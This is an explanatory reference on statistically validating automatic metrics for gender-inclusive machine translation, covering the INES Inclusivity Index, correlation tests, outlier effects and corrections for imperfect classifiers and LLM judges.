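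Karl Pearson, after whom r is named, described the general problem in 1897. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* summarizes his result. If three random quantities x, y and z vary to the same relative degree, the ratios x/z and y/z will have a correlation of around 0.5 because they share z. Pearson thought that researchers who correlate such ratios should always state how much of the correlation comes from the shared denominator.

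Medicine has a closer parallel, because diagnostic tests also have to be checked against a standard. If the test is itself part of that standard, the result is incorporation bias, which makes the test look more accurate than it is, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. This often happens when the standard is a doctor's diagnosis and the doctor used the test to reach it. INES also resembles what *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls differential verification, where some patients get one reference standard and the rest get another, which can bias the result in either direction.

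The automatic labels may still be correct. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of systems that look for dental disease on X-rays, distinguishes a reference standard's independence from its accuracy, and the same distinction applies to INES. Few people would dispute that a translation with "policeman" is non-inclusive by INES's definition, so the human score may be very accurate. But it can't serve as an independent check on those 1,494 automatic labels. If the program mislabelled some of them, perhaps because "his" referred to a different person from the one being tested, the same mistake would enter both the metric and the human score and raise their correlation. To test the whole metric, annotators would have to label a random sample of all the translations without seeing the program's labels.

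### How mistranslations raise the Index

The Index subtracts only the translations that contain a listed non-inclusive term, so every mistranslation without that term counts as inclusive. A system that printed 162 blank lines would score 100%. (Accuracy would be undefined for it, since there would be nothing to divide by, and its coverage of zero would give the problem away.)

AIRC comes closest to this among the 13 systems. Its coverage of 53.70% means that 87 of its 162 translations contained an annotated term and 75 did not. Its Accuracy of 37.93% means that 33 of the 87 were inclusive and 54 were not. The human score of 59.03% must be 85/144, because no other fraction with a denominator up to 162 rounds to it. People therefore judged 144 translations and excluded 18 as errors. Of the 85 inclusive translations, 33 were matches and 52 came from the manual reading of the 75 out-of-coverage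 translations. Those 75 also included the 18 errors and 5 non-inclusive translations. The same steps give the counts for every other system.

| Reconstructed counts | AIRC | ONLINE-W | All 13 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive match | 33 | 59 | 607 |
| Non-inclusive match | 54 | 63 | 887 |
| Out of coverage, inclusive | 52 | 38 | 522 |
| Out of coverage, non-inclusive | 5 | 1 | 41 |
| Out of coverage, translation error | 18 | 1 | 49 |
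| Total | 162 | 162 | 2,106 |

The Index for AIRC is 1 − 54/162 = 66.67%. This is 7.6 points above the human score, the largest gap for any system. About 4.2 points of the gap come from the 18 errors and 3.5 from the 5 non-inclusive terms that the program missed.

AIRC also shows that the Index can rank the wrong system higher. It has a higher Index than ONLINE-W because it produced fewer of the listed non-inclusive terms (54 against 63), but it also produced fewer translations with an acceptable inclusive term (85 against 97). AIRC mistranslated the term in 18 sentences, which left fewer sentences where it could use a non-inclusive term such as "policeman" or "mankind".

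Savoldi and colleagues left mistranslations out of the human score, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn how inclusive a system is when its translation makes sense. Someone choosing a translation system may care more about how often it produces a term that is both correct and inclusive. For that purpose, a mistranslation is a failure, and the human score should be the number of inclusive translations divided by all 162.

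This second definition reverses the comparison. AIRC's human score falls to 85/162, or 52.47%, and AIRC drops from third place to seventh, where Accuracy also ranks it. Recalculating r from the reconstructed counts for all 13 systems gives about 0.99 for Accuracy and 0.91 for the Index. Accuracy now puts three pairs of systems in the wrong order and the Index puts seven, the reverse of their earlier totals.

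The change affects only 49 of the 2,106 translations, and more than a third of those come from a single system. Which metric has the higher correlation therefore depends on how one treats a small number of bad translations, which has little to do with gender. The new coefficients don't establish that Accuracy is the better metric either, because they are subject to the same overlap and Accuracy still puts most systems well below the human figure.

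### What people found in the unmatched translations

The manual reading provides a much better argument for the Index. Accuracy and the Index differ only in what they assume about out-of-coverage translations, and people read all 612 of these. Excluding 49 errors, 522 of the remaining 563 (93%) were inclusive, compared with only 41% of the translations that the program could match. Earlier studies of Spanish, French and Italian had found the two groups to be similar. For translations into English, Accuracy's assumption that the groups are similar is badly wrong, while the Index's assumption that unmatched translations are inclusive is nearly right.

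This finding doesn't depend on any coefficient, and it would be just as convincing with three systems as with 13. It uses only labels that people assigned, so the overlap doesn't affect it either.

In all 41 non-inclusive translations, the system had used a listed non-inclusive term but in a different grammatical number from the list, such as "freshman" where INES has "freshmen". The annotators found no non-inclusive word that was missing from the list altogether. This supports the Index's assumption that English has few enough such words for a list to cover. An easy repair would be to match both the singular and the plural of each term. That would have caught all 41, and the Index would then differ from the human score only because of mistranslations.

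Mistranslations are harder to deal with. Reporting coverage next to the Index helps a little, since AIRC has the lowest coverage of the 13 systems. But GPT-4 has the second lowest for a different reason. Of its 57 out-of-coverage translations, 53 were inclusive alternatives and only 3 were errors. Low coverage can mean that a system paraphrases well or that it translates badly, and to find out which, somebody has to read the output or at least measure its general quality.

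Savoldi and colleagues recognize this limit. They recommend the Index for the conditions of their study, in which they expected systems to translate well and make few errors, and they ask for further validation elsewhere. Most of the systems met this expectation. When AIRC is excluded, 31 of 1,944 translations (1.6%) were errors. AIRC did not meet it, with an error rate of 11%.

They also limit the recommendation to English and suggest that other target languages may need their own metrics. In Italian, for example, a list might pair the masculine *eletto* ("elected") with a neutral phrase. If a system used the masculine *selezionato* ("selected") instead, its translation would match neither entry, and the Index would count it as inclusive.

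## When does a higher correlation show that one metric is better?

Savoldi and colleagues preferred the Inclusivity Index to Inclusivity Accuracy because its scores correlated more closely with their human scores. Its Pearson's r, calculated over 13 systems, was 0.014 higher. Such a difference is good evidence that one metric is better only if it would probably hold for a different set of systems, and this one might not.

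The statistics for INES in this section are this reference's calculations from the published scores. Savoldi and colleagues published the coefficients but did not publish these tests. The calculations take the human scores as given, so they can't correct for the reuse of the metrics' labels in those scores.

### How uncertain each correlation is

Savoldi and colleagues recommend the Index for measuring inclusive translation into English in general, so the 13 systems have to represent others, which makes the result uncertain. No test would be necessary if the claim were only that the Index correlated better across those 13, since they were all the systems in that year's comparison.

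The usual way to put an interval around r is Fisher's transformation. Sample correlations near 1 have a lopsided distribution, because they can fall a long way but can't rise above 1. Fisher's z stretches the scale so that the distribution is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Standard error of z = 1 / √(n − 3)

For the Index, r = 0.9738 gives z = 2.16. With n = 13 the standard error is 0.316, so the 95% interval for z is 2.16 ± 0.62, or 1.54 to 2.78. Converting these limits back to correlations gives about 0.91 to 0.99. The same steps for Accuracy give about 0.87 to 0.99.

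These intervals are probably too narrow. Fisher's method assumes that the systems are independent draws from a population where the two sets of scores are jointly normal. But two of the 13 systems are versions of the same model, NLLB, and GPT-4 scores far above the rest.

### Williams' test for the difference

The two intervals overlap almost completely, but overlap is a poor test of whether the correlations differ. Both correlations use the same systems and the same human scores, and the two metrics' scores correlate with each other at 0.895. An unusual set of systems would therefore tend to raise or lower both coefficients together, so the difference between them is more certain than either coefficient alone.

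Williams' test is designed for two correlations that share a variable, here the human score. Let r_I and r_A be the correlations of the Index and Accuracy with the human score, r_IA the correlation between the two metrics, and r̄ the average of r_I and r_A. Then:

t = (r_I − r_A) × √( (n − 1)(1 + r_IA) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r_IA)³ ) )

K = 1 − r_I² − r_A² − r_IA² + 2 × r_I × r_A × r_IA

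The test compares the result with a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. K is close to zero when any one of the three sets of scores is nearly predictable from the other two. A small K makes t larger, so a small gap between the correlations is stronger evidence that they differ when there is little unexplained variation that could have produced it.

For INES, K is about 0.0025 and t is about 0.78, with 10 degrees of freedom. The two-sided p-value is about 0.45, so if the two metrics had equal correlations with human scores, a gap at least this large would appear in about 45% of samples of 13 systems. The t value would have to exceed 2.23 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

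WMT has used the same test to pick the winning general quality metrics, a practice that Mathur and colleagues trace to a 2014 paper by Yvette Graham and Timothy Baldwin. A metric wins for a language pair if no other metric significantly outperforms it. Accuracy and the Index would share first place on INES under that rule.

### What happens when one system is removed

A single p-value doesn't show where a gap comes from. Removing one system at a time does, and in INES two systems matter most.

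| Systems included | r: Accuracy | r: Index | τ: Accuracy | τ: Index | ρ: Accuracy | ρ: Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.960 | 0.974 | 0.821 | 0.923 | 0.929 | 0.984 |
| Without GPT4-5shot | 0.894 | 0.940 | 0.788 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.979 |
| Without AIRC | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.909 | 0.939 | 0.979 | 0.986 |
| Without either | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.891 | 0.927 | 0.973 | 0.982 |

GPT-4 raises both values of r. Its human score is 76.73, more than 16 points above the next system's, and it alone accounts for 57% of the squared variation in the human scores. Both metrics rank it first, but it is easy to tell apart from the other systems. Without it, the 95% intervals widen to about 0.66 to 0.97 for Accuracy and 0.79 to 0.98 for the Index. The gap between the two correlations grows to 0.046, but with 12 systems and lower correlations, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (t about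 0.91, p about 0.38).

AIRC has the opposite effect, since it lowers Accuracy's correlation much more than the Index's. Without AIRC, the gap in r shrinks from 0.014 to 0.002 (t about 0.35, p about 0.73). Apart from the four pairs involving AIRC, Accuracy misorders only one pair that the Index orders correctly, ONLINE-A and ONLINE-B. Their human scores are 55.28 and 56.25, a difference of one or two sentences out of 162.

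AIRC is a real system and Accuracy did score it wrongly, so removing it doesn't give a truer estimate. But the Index's lead depends mostly on how the metrics score a system that often mistranslates and uses neither annotated term in almost half of its translations, and INES contains only one such system.

The Index leads on r, τ and ρ, but all three coefficients summarize the same 13 pairs of scores, so anything peculiar about those systems can affect all three. Removing AIRC shrinks the Index's lead by 83% on r, 70% on τ and 87% on ρ. If the two metrics were equally good, the chance of the Index leading on all three would be much closer to 1/2 than to the 1/8 expected from three independent comparisons. A second confirmation would need new systems, or at least new sentences.

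### Outliers among general translation metrics

Researchers who study general quality metrics ran into the same problem with more data. For English–German in 2019, Mathur and colleagues found that BLEU had an r of 0.97 with human ratings, hardly worse than the 0.99 of two newer metrics, ESIM and YiSi-1. Without two unusually weak systems, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.81, while those of ESIM and YiSi-1 fell only to 0.93 and 0.92. The outliers had hidden a real difference between the metrics, because every metric gave them low scores.

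Outliers can also make a metric's correlation lower than it is for the other systems alone. For Gujarati–English, most metrics scored one outlier too high, and removing it raised BLEU's r from 0.83 to 0.97.

To avoid picking outliers by eye, Mathur and colleagues use the median, which extreme scores hardly affect. For human scores s:

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

Robust score of a system = (s − median(s)) / MAD

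They remove any system whose robust score is above 2.5 or below −2.5. In INES the median human score is 55.28 and the MAD is 5.56, which gives GPT-4 a robust score of 3.9. The next most extreme system, NLLB_Greedy, is at −2.0, so the rule removes only GPT-4.

By design, the rule uses only human scores. Other methods remove points far from the general trend between metric and human scores, but such a point may be a metric's mistake, which the study is meant to detect. AIRC is one such point, and the rule keeps it because people gave it an ordinary score. Mathur and colleagues are similarly wary of reporting only the correlation without outliers, since in the Gujarati case that would hide an error that most metrics made. It is better to report the correlation both with and without outliers.

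Even without outliers, r is unreliable for a handful of similar systems. On German–English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 across the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 across the top four, which include three of the same systems. Mathur and colleagues conclude that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve.

### Comparing systems in pairs

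One extreme system can't dominate pairwise accuracy, because each system appears in the same number of pairs. On INES, the Index orders 75 of 78 pairs correctly (96%) and Accuracy orders 71 correctly (91%).

The errors are less serious than the percentages suggest. For every pair that either metric gets wrong, the two human scores are less than 4 points apart. A human score based on about 160 sentences has a standard error of about 4 points, so another set of sentences might well have changed the human order of these pairs. (Comparing two systems on the same sentences is somewhat more precise than this figure implies.)

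A metric also shouldn't show differences that people don't see. Mathur and colleagues checked this on 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT's 2019 comparison. In more than half of the pairs where BLEU showed a statistically significant difference of up to 3 points, human ratings showed no significant difference. When the BLEU difference was 3 to 5 points, people judged about a quarter of the pairs to be of similar quality. When BLEU showed no significant difference, people preferred one of the two systems about half the time. The five metrics also tended to be wrong about the same pairs. More than half of the wrong decisions by any one metric were shared by the other four. Agreement among several metrics is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, for much the same reason as agreement among several coefficients.

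Soft pairwise accuracy gives partial credit when the human ranking of two systems is uncertain. Two pairs of systems from INES illustrate this. Their p-values are approximate because they are calculated as if the two systems' translations were independent samples.

- People scored ONLINE-M 0.27 points above Lan-BridgeMT, which gives a p-value of about 0.48 for ONLINE-M being better. The Index puts it 1.23 points below, for a p-value of about 0.59. The order is wrong, but the Index gets 1 − 0.11 = 0.89 for the pair.
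- People scored ONLINE-W 1.22 points above AIRC (p about 0.41). The Index puts it 5.56 points below (p about 0.85), so it gets only 0.56.

Ordinary pairwise accuracy gives the Index zero for both pairs. Soft pairwise accuracy penalizes it mainly for the second pair, where confidence in the Index's ranking is fairly high but confidence in the human ranking is not.

Ties are a separate problem, mostly at sentence level. People often rate two translations as equal, but many metrics give continuous scores that almost never tie exactly. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration to their tie-aware accuracy, which counts a metric's near-equal scores as ties. Shayegh and colleagues cite later work that found such methods unreliable, and they use pairwise accuracy only at system level, where averages over many sentences are rarely equal.

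### Sentinel metrics

Another way to check a validation method is to include a metric that ought to do badly. In 2024, Stefano Perrella and colleagues introduced such "sentinel" metrics, which are trained with access to only part of the information they would need. The decoy described earlier, which scored translations from the source sentence alone, was one of them. If a sentinel ranks highly, a high rank in that validation doesn't mean much.

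A harder case is the sentinel that reads the translation but not the source. It can notice awkward wording, but it has no way of knowing whether a fluent sentence says the wrong thing. DiIanni and Deutsch compared where it ranked among 26 metrics on English–German translations under four methods:

| Validation method | Score of the translation-only sentinel | Rank of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-aware pairwise accuracy | 0.517 | 6th |
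| Pearson's r over all translations | 0.306 | 10th |
| Pearson's r within each source sentence | 0.298 | 11th |
| Pairwise Difference Pearson | 0.223 | 16th |

Tie-aware accuracy ranked the sentinel above COMET-22, a metric that uses the source, the translation and a human reference. DiIanni and Deutsch's own method, Pairwise Difference Pearson, correlates differences between translations of the same sentence. It ranked COMET-22 nine places higher.

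They attribute this to tie-aware accuracy counting every reversed pair equally, so that many small errors outweigh a few serious ones. To test this, they built an artificial metric for each category of translation error, which detects that category perfectly and ignores everything else. Under their method, a category's result correlated more strongly with how heavily annotators penalized each error (Spearman's ρ of 0.74, against 0.30 for tie-aware accuracy). Under tie-aware accuracy, it correlated more strongly with how often the error occurred (0.66, against 0.40 for their method).

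This is a good argument for their method if serious errors should matter most, but it doesn't prove that the sentinel belongs 16th. Fluency is part of translation quality, so this sentinel is at least slightly informative, and nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics.

Researchers could use sentinels when validating gender metrics too. For INES, a general quality metric such as BLEU is an obvious candidate because it doesn't measure inclusivity directly. If BLEU scores across the 13 systems also correlated strongly with the human inclusivity scores, a correlation of 0.97 would be less impressive. The earlier calculation with arbitrary labels, which still gave both metrics an r above 0.9, has a similar purpose.

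### How the choice of systems favours some metrics

The set of systems can also affect the result in less visible ways than through outliers. WMT's systems differ more in adequacy (whether the meaning is right) than in fluency, and Shayegh and colleagues tested whether this changes which metric ranks first.

They built artificial systems from existing translations. For each sentence, they ranked the available translations by adequacy and gave the best to the first artificial system, the second best to the next, and so on. This produced systems that differed very widely in adequacy. They did the same for fluency, then combined the two sets so that neither quality dominated.

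Two metrics reversed their order between the original and balanced systems, although the metrics and the underlying translations were the same. On the original systems, CometKiwi 22 XXL had the highest pairwise accuracy of 13 metrics (0.889), and the researchers' own version of MetricX was seventh (0.862). On the balanced systems, MetricX was third (0.833) and CometKiwi was seventh (0.805).

Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) object that the artificial systems are unlike any real one, so they keep the real systems and give some more weight than others. They also show that the natural balance varies widely, with adequacy's share of the combined variance in adequacy and fluency ranging from 0.23 to more than 0.99 across 11 WMT datasets. Changing the balance reordered several versions of the metrics MetricX and xCOMET on Chinese–English data from 2023, but hardly changed the order on English–German data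 from 2024.

Shayegh and Kazemi's most relevant result for INES comes from removing systems one at a time, as in the table above. For each dataset, which had between 12 and 16 systems, they ranked the metrics once with each system omitted and compared the rankings with one another. The average τ between rankings ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 across datasets. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.67 means that two rankings disagree about one pair of metrics in six, even though each is based on only one system that the other lacks.

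Keeping the balance between adequacy and fluency fixed did not make the rankings stable, and Shayegh and Kazemi leave the main cause as an open question. So no known adjustment would make a comparison based on 13 systems reliable. A researcher can repeat the calculation, leaving out one system at a time, and report how much the result changes.

The INES systems vary in how often they use masculine terms, paraphrase and mistranslate. The Index handles paraphrases well and mistranslations badly, so its rank among inclusivity metrics depends on whether paraphrases or mistranslations are more common in the systems tested.

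### When the systems are nearly as good as people

Strong systems make the problem worse because their human scores are close together. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) studied English–Russian translations from seven leading systems in WMT's 2024 comparison, along with a human translation. On their sample, WMT's human scores separated the eight into only two statistically distinct groups, one of which contained seven of them. Scores from professional linguists working without time pressure separated them into seven groups.

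The linguists' scores agree with WMT's on the order of 25 of the 28 pairs, but the linguists moved the human translation from third place to first. A metric that matched the linguists exactly would therefore misorder three pairs when judged by WMT's scores. A rival metric could beat it on those scores by reproducing WMT's order, including whatever part of that order is due to chance. When the human scores barely separate the systems, a small difference between two metrics' correlations is very weak evidence about either metric.

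WMT has changed its methods in response to several of these problems. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by developers of translation models, the 2026 comparison judged metrics by soft pairwise accuracy at system level and Pairwise Difference Pearson at sentence level, and averaged the two. Both improve on a single r across systems. But the average can hide that a metric is good at one level and poor at the other, so the separate figures are still worth reading.

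### Does "not significant" mean "equally good"?

A p-value of 0.45 doesn't show that the two metrics are equal. With only 13 systems, Williams' test would miss many real differences. Mathur and colleagues give an example from English–Kazakh, where nine systems remained after they removed two outliers. The metric chrF had an r of 0.90 and YiSi-2 only 0.69, yet no metric was significantly better than YiSi-2 by Williams' test.

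An interval for the gap is more informative than the p-value. Zou's method, which combines the Fisher intervals for the two coefficients and allows for the correlation between the coefficients, gives a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.10 for the Index's r minus Accuracy's. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial advantage for the Index, no difference, or a modest advantage for Accuracy. To show that the metrics are equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance what gap is too small to matter, perhaps 0.02, and then find that the whole interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02, but this one extends past both limits.

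These correlations can't show which metric is better, but other evidence can. The Index is closer than Accuracy to the human percentage for all 13 systems. If each metric were equally likely to be closer on any given system, the chance that either one would be closer on all 13 would be about 1 in 4,000. This calculation uses the same imperfect human scores and treats the systems as independent, which the two NLLB versions are not. Even so, the probability is far below p = 0.45. Thirteen systems are enough to show that the Index estimates these percentages better, but not that it correlates better with them.

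If all three correlations stayed as they are, the gap would become significant at about 70 systems. A study would need about 135 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of that size. Adding several systems like AIRC would show whether its effect on Accuracy is typical, but adding dozens of fluent systems with few mistranslations would probably help little, because the two metrics already have nearly the same correlation without AIRC.

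Resampling the sentences would instead show whether the gap depends on the particular 162 sentences. In a bootstrap, a program draws a new test suite of the same size from the existing sentences, allowing repeats, and recalculates every system's scores and both correlations. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps gives an interval for the gap. For INES, the program should draw whole groups of sentences that test the same pair of terms, because a system that writes "policeman" in one sentence is likely to write it in the next. The bootstrap requires the label of every translation, which the published table of system scores doesn't contain.

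A bootstrap over sentences keeps the same 13 systems in every round, so it doesn't measure how the result would change with other systems. The program can also resample systems, but only from these 13. About 35% of such samples would leave out AIRC, and in most of the rest, the only system that mistranslates as often as AIRC would be AIRC itself, sometimes counted more than once.

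## Can a metric rank systems well and still mislabel translations?

A metric can rank systems correctly and still mislabel many translations, because errors that shift every system's total by a similar amount don't change the ranking. To find out how often the metric's labels are right, researchers have to compare them with human labels one translation at a time.

### Checking labels one by one

In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues compared WinoMT's gender labels with human ones. For each system and language, they asked two native speakers to mark the gender of one person in each of 100 random translations, which produced 9,600 annotations. (That total fits six systems in eight languages, although the paper reports scores for only 33 of those 48 combinations.) The annotators worked from the translated sentence, so the comparison could reveal both wrong word alignments and misread gender endings.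 The metric agreed with the human labels 87% of the time on average, and above 85% for every system and language. Two annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time, and Stanovsky and colleagues attributed the disagreements to some incoherent translations.

About one in eight of the metric's labels differs from a person's. A system ranking wouldn't show this, even if it matched a human ranking perfectly. The difference matters to anyone using the labels individually, for example to pick out sentences for correction. But the rate is close to the best anyone could expect, since people disagree with each other on about one label in ten.

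The 87% figure is less informative about a system's score. In Spanish, the four commercial systems had gender accuracies of 45.6%, 47.3%, 53.1% and 59.4%. If 13% of a system's labels are wrong and every error counts a wrong translation as correct, its score is 13 points too high, which is nearly as large as the 13.8-point gap between the best and worst systems. If the errors split evenly between too generous and too harsh, they cancel out and the score is right. Some known causes of error, such as Hebrew spelling that hides a baker's gender, probably affect every system in a similar way, which would shift all the scores together without changing their order.

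### A rank correlation of 0.91 with poor labels

Savoldi and colleagues' 2024 study of gender-neutral translation from English into Italian tested how well a classifier ranked systems and how well it labeled translations. The classifier labels a whole translation "neutral" or "gendered". They compared its labels with human labels on nine sets of translations of the same 200 sentences. The annotators agreed closely on these labels, but much less on whether a neutral wording was acceptable.

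Three sets came from Amazon Translate, DeepL and GPT-4 with no instruction to be neutral. The other six came from GPT-4 with prompts that contained three examples of neutral translation. The "Contr" prompts showed gendered and neutral versions side by side. The "CoT-src" prompts had GPT-4 identify the relevant English terms first, and the "CoT-tgt" prompts had it write a gendered Italian version and then neutralize it. "S" means the examples used terms that also occur in the test set, and "NS" means they didn't.

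Kendall's τ between the classifier's ranking of the nine sets and the human ranking was 0.91. But on Amazon's translations, the classifier's F1 for the label "neutral" was only 7.84%.

The paper reports F1 scores without the underlying counts, but the scores are precise enough to reconstruct the counts. Amazon's F1 is 7.84% for "neutral", or 4/51, and 86.53% for "gendered", or 302/349. With 200 translations, these fractions require 2 correct "neutral" labels, 151 correct "gendered" labels and 47 errors. The overall F1 of 85.35% weights each label by the number of translations that people gave it, and this matches the other figures only if people labelled 3 translations neutral. The classifier therefore missed 1 neutral translation and wrongly labelled 46 gendered ones neutral. The same method gives the counts for the other rows.

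| Translations | Neutral: people | Neutral: classifier | Wrongly labelled neutral | Wrongly labelled gendered | F1, neutral (%) | F1, overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 | 48 | 46 | 1 | 7.84 | 85.35 |
| DeepL | 3 | 43 | 41 | 1 | 8.70 | 86.94 |
| GPT-4, uninstructed | 3 | 47 | 44 | 0 | 12.00 | 86.30 |
| CoT-src_NS | 127 | 155 | 35 | 7 | 85.11 | 77.55 |
| CoT-src_S | 128 | 160 | 35 | 3 | 86.81 | 79.34 |
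| Contr_S | 138 | 164 | 32 | 6 | 87.42 | 79.30 |
| Contr_NS | 143 | 164 | 34 | 13 | 84.69 | 74.65 |
| CoT-tgt_NS | 145 | 171 | 35 | 9 | 86.08 | 75.50 |
| CoT-tgt_S | 145 | 169 | 31 | 7 | 87.90 | 79.07 |

(The paper prints 87.08 for the neutral F1 of CoT-tgt_NS. No set of whole numbers fits that value together with the other two scores, but 86.08 fits exactly, so the printed figure is probably a typing error.)

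The classifier labels 48 of Amazon's translations as neutral, but 46 of them are gendered. Its labels give Amazon a neutral translation rate of 24%, compared with 1.5% from human annotation.

The overall F1 does not show this. It is higher for Amazon than for any of the prompted sets, because people labelled 197 of Amazon's 200 translations gendered and the classifier labelled 151 of those correctly. A program that labelled everything gendered would have an overall F1 of about 98%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.05 for Amazon and 0.50 for Contr_S.

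### Why the ranking was still right

Nine sets make 36 pairs, 18 of which compare an uninstructed system with a prompted one. People found 3 neutral translations in each uninstructed set and at least 127 in each prompted one. Any usable metric would detect a gap that large. A metric that detected only this gap, giving all the uninstructed sets one score and all the prompted sets another, would already have a τ_b of 0.75.

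The classifier did better than that. Of the 15 pairs of prompted sets, people tied one and the classifier tied another, and the classifier put the other 13 in the same order as people did. Some of this may be luck, since people found 127 neutral translations in one set and 128 in the next. The reconstructed counts give a τ_b of 0.93 over all nine sets, and rounding in the human percentages could explain the difference from the published 0.91.

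The classifier's errors hardly changed the order of the six prompted sets, mostly because they were similar in each. In every set, it labelled 31 to 35 gendered translations neutral and missed 3 to 13 neutral ones, so it overcounted neutral translations by 21 to 32.

The classifier's errors distorted the comparison between prompted and uninstructed translations. Human annotators labeled 69% of Contr_S's translations neutral and 1.5% of Amazon's, which is a 46-fold difference. The classifier labeled 82% and 24% neutral, which reduced the difference to about 3.4-fold. Savoldi and colleagues noticed that the classifier's percentages differed from the human ones, and their main results use the human labels.

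### Correcting a measured share

Researchers who know a metric's error rates can correct the percentage it reports. The standard method comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the method for language models that grade other models' output.

The method needs two rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly neutral translations that the metric labels neutral, which is the same as recall for that label. Specificity is the share of truly gendered translations that it labels gendered. Let θ be the true share of neutral translations and p the share that the metric reports. The metric's "neutral" labels are a mixture of correct ones and mistakes:

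p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Contr_S, the classifier's rate is p = 164/200 = 0.82, with a sensitivity of 132/138 ≈ 0.957 and a specificity of 30/62 ≈ 0.484. The formula gives θ = 0.304/0.440 = 0.69, which necessarily matches the human figure because sensitivity and specificity were calculated from the same 200 translations. The correction is useful only for translations that nobody has read, such as those the same prompt would produce for the other 550 ambiguous sentences in the test set.

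The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect metric and 0 for one that guesses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a metric better than guessing, so J must be positive. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator and makes the result less reliable.

On Amazon's translations, J is about 0.43, so dividing by it turns each point of error in p into 2.3 points of error in the corrected share. Specificity is estimated from 197 gendered translations and has a standard error of 3 points, which becomes about 7 points after the division. Reading 200 random translations without using the classifier would estimate the same share with a standard error of less than 1 point. The correction is therefore nearly useless when neutral translations are this rare.

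### When the error rates don't carry over

The correction can reuse error rates from one round of human labelling only if those rates stay the same for every new system. The neutrality classifier's rates changed between systems, with a specificity of about 0.77 on Amazon's translations and 0.48 on those from Contr_S.

Correcting the Contr_S figure with Amazon's specificity and Contr_S's own sensitivity would give 81% neutral, compared with the 69% that people found. This would remove only about 1 point of the 13-point overestimate. Using Amazon's sensitivity as well would give an impossible 135%, though that sensitivity was estimated from only 3 neutral translations.

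Savoldi and colleagues don't explain why specificity fell, but partly neutral translations are a likely cause. For this comparison, they counted a translation as gendered if it marked even one person's gender unnecessarily. Translations that mixed gendered and neutral wording were common in GPT-4's prompted output. A translation with one gendered word among several neutral phrases is presumably harder to recognize as gendered than one that is masculine throughout.

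Error rates carry over much better between similar outputs. Applying the Contr_S rates to the other five prompted sets gives corrected shares that differ from the human shares by about 3 points on average and 5 at most, while the uncorrected shares are 13 points too high on average. But people must label some output from both systems to know whether they are similar enough.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when researchers compare two models using the same error rates for both. In that case the corrected difference between systems A and B is:

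θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B) / J

A shared correction therefore can't change the order of two systems, or any correlation coefficient across a set of systems. It only widens the gaps between their scores, so two systems that the metric ranked in the wrong order stay in the wrong order, but further apart.

Fiedler found such a case with two language models answering biology questions from the multi-subject benchmark MMLU-Pro. One judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave a confidently negative estimate of the difference between them when the true difference was positive. In Fiedler's simulations, when J differed enough between models, this correction made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected.

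Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them before trusting a shared correction, but warns that a small difference isn't enough. In the Italian data, J is nearly the same for Amazon (0.43) and Contr_S (0.44) because higher sensitivity on Contr_S offsets its lower specificity. Researchers should also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

### Adding a small human sample

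Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a large set of automatic ones without carrying error rates from one system to another. People label a random sample of a system's translations. The metric labels the same sample and all the remaining translations. In the version that Fiedler tested, called PPI++, the estimate is:

Estimated share = human share in the sample + λ × (metric's share in the rest − metric's share in the sample)

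The estimate starts from the share of translations that human annotators labelled neutral. The metric only helps judge whether the annotated sample happened to contain unusually many or few neutral translations. If the metric always overstates the neutral share by 13 points, the same error appears in its shares for the sample and the full set, and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

λ sets the metric's weight in the estimate, and the method chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. For Contr_S, with 200 labelled translations and 550 unlabelled ones, the best λ would be about 0.47. Suppose the classifier classified 78% of the 550 as neutral, against 82% of the 200. The labelled sample would then look slightly too neutral, so the method would lower the estimate to 0.69 + 0.47 × (0.78 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67.

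For Amazon, the best λ would be about 0.03, so the method would give the classifier's labels almost no weight. Adding those labels to 200 human-annotated translations would make the estimate as precise as having people annotate about 252 translations for Contr_S, but only 202 for Amazon.

A poor metric therefore does little harm under this method, whereas it can make the Rogan–Gladen correction badly wrong. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference about as often as they should, even when the judge's accuracy differed greatly between the two models. The disadvantage is that people must label a separate random sample for each system. If they label only the translations that were difficult for the metric, the two shares no longer have the same bias, so the bias doesn't cancel.

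None of this repairs an individual label. Both methods estimate how many translations are neutral, and neither can tell a user which ones.

### Language models as judges

Savoldi and colleagues later replaced the Italian classifier with a language model for mGeNTE, their test suite in four languages. They adapted the phrase-by-phrase prompt from Piergentili and colleagues. The model lists every phrase that refers to people and marks each as masculine, feminine or neutral. It then checks the phrases against the English source and labels the sentence neutral only if all of them are neutral. This addresses partly neutral translations directly, since the prompt makes the model look at each person separately. The list also lets a human reader see which phrase led to a wrong label.

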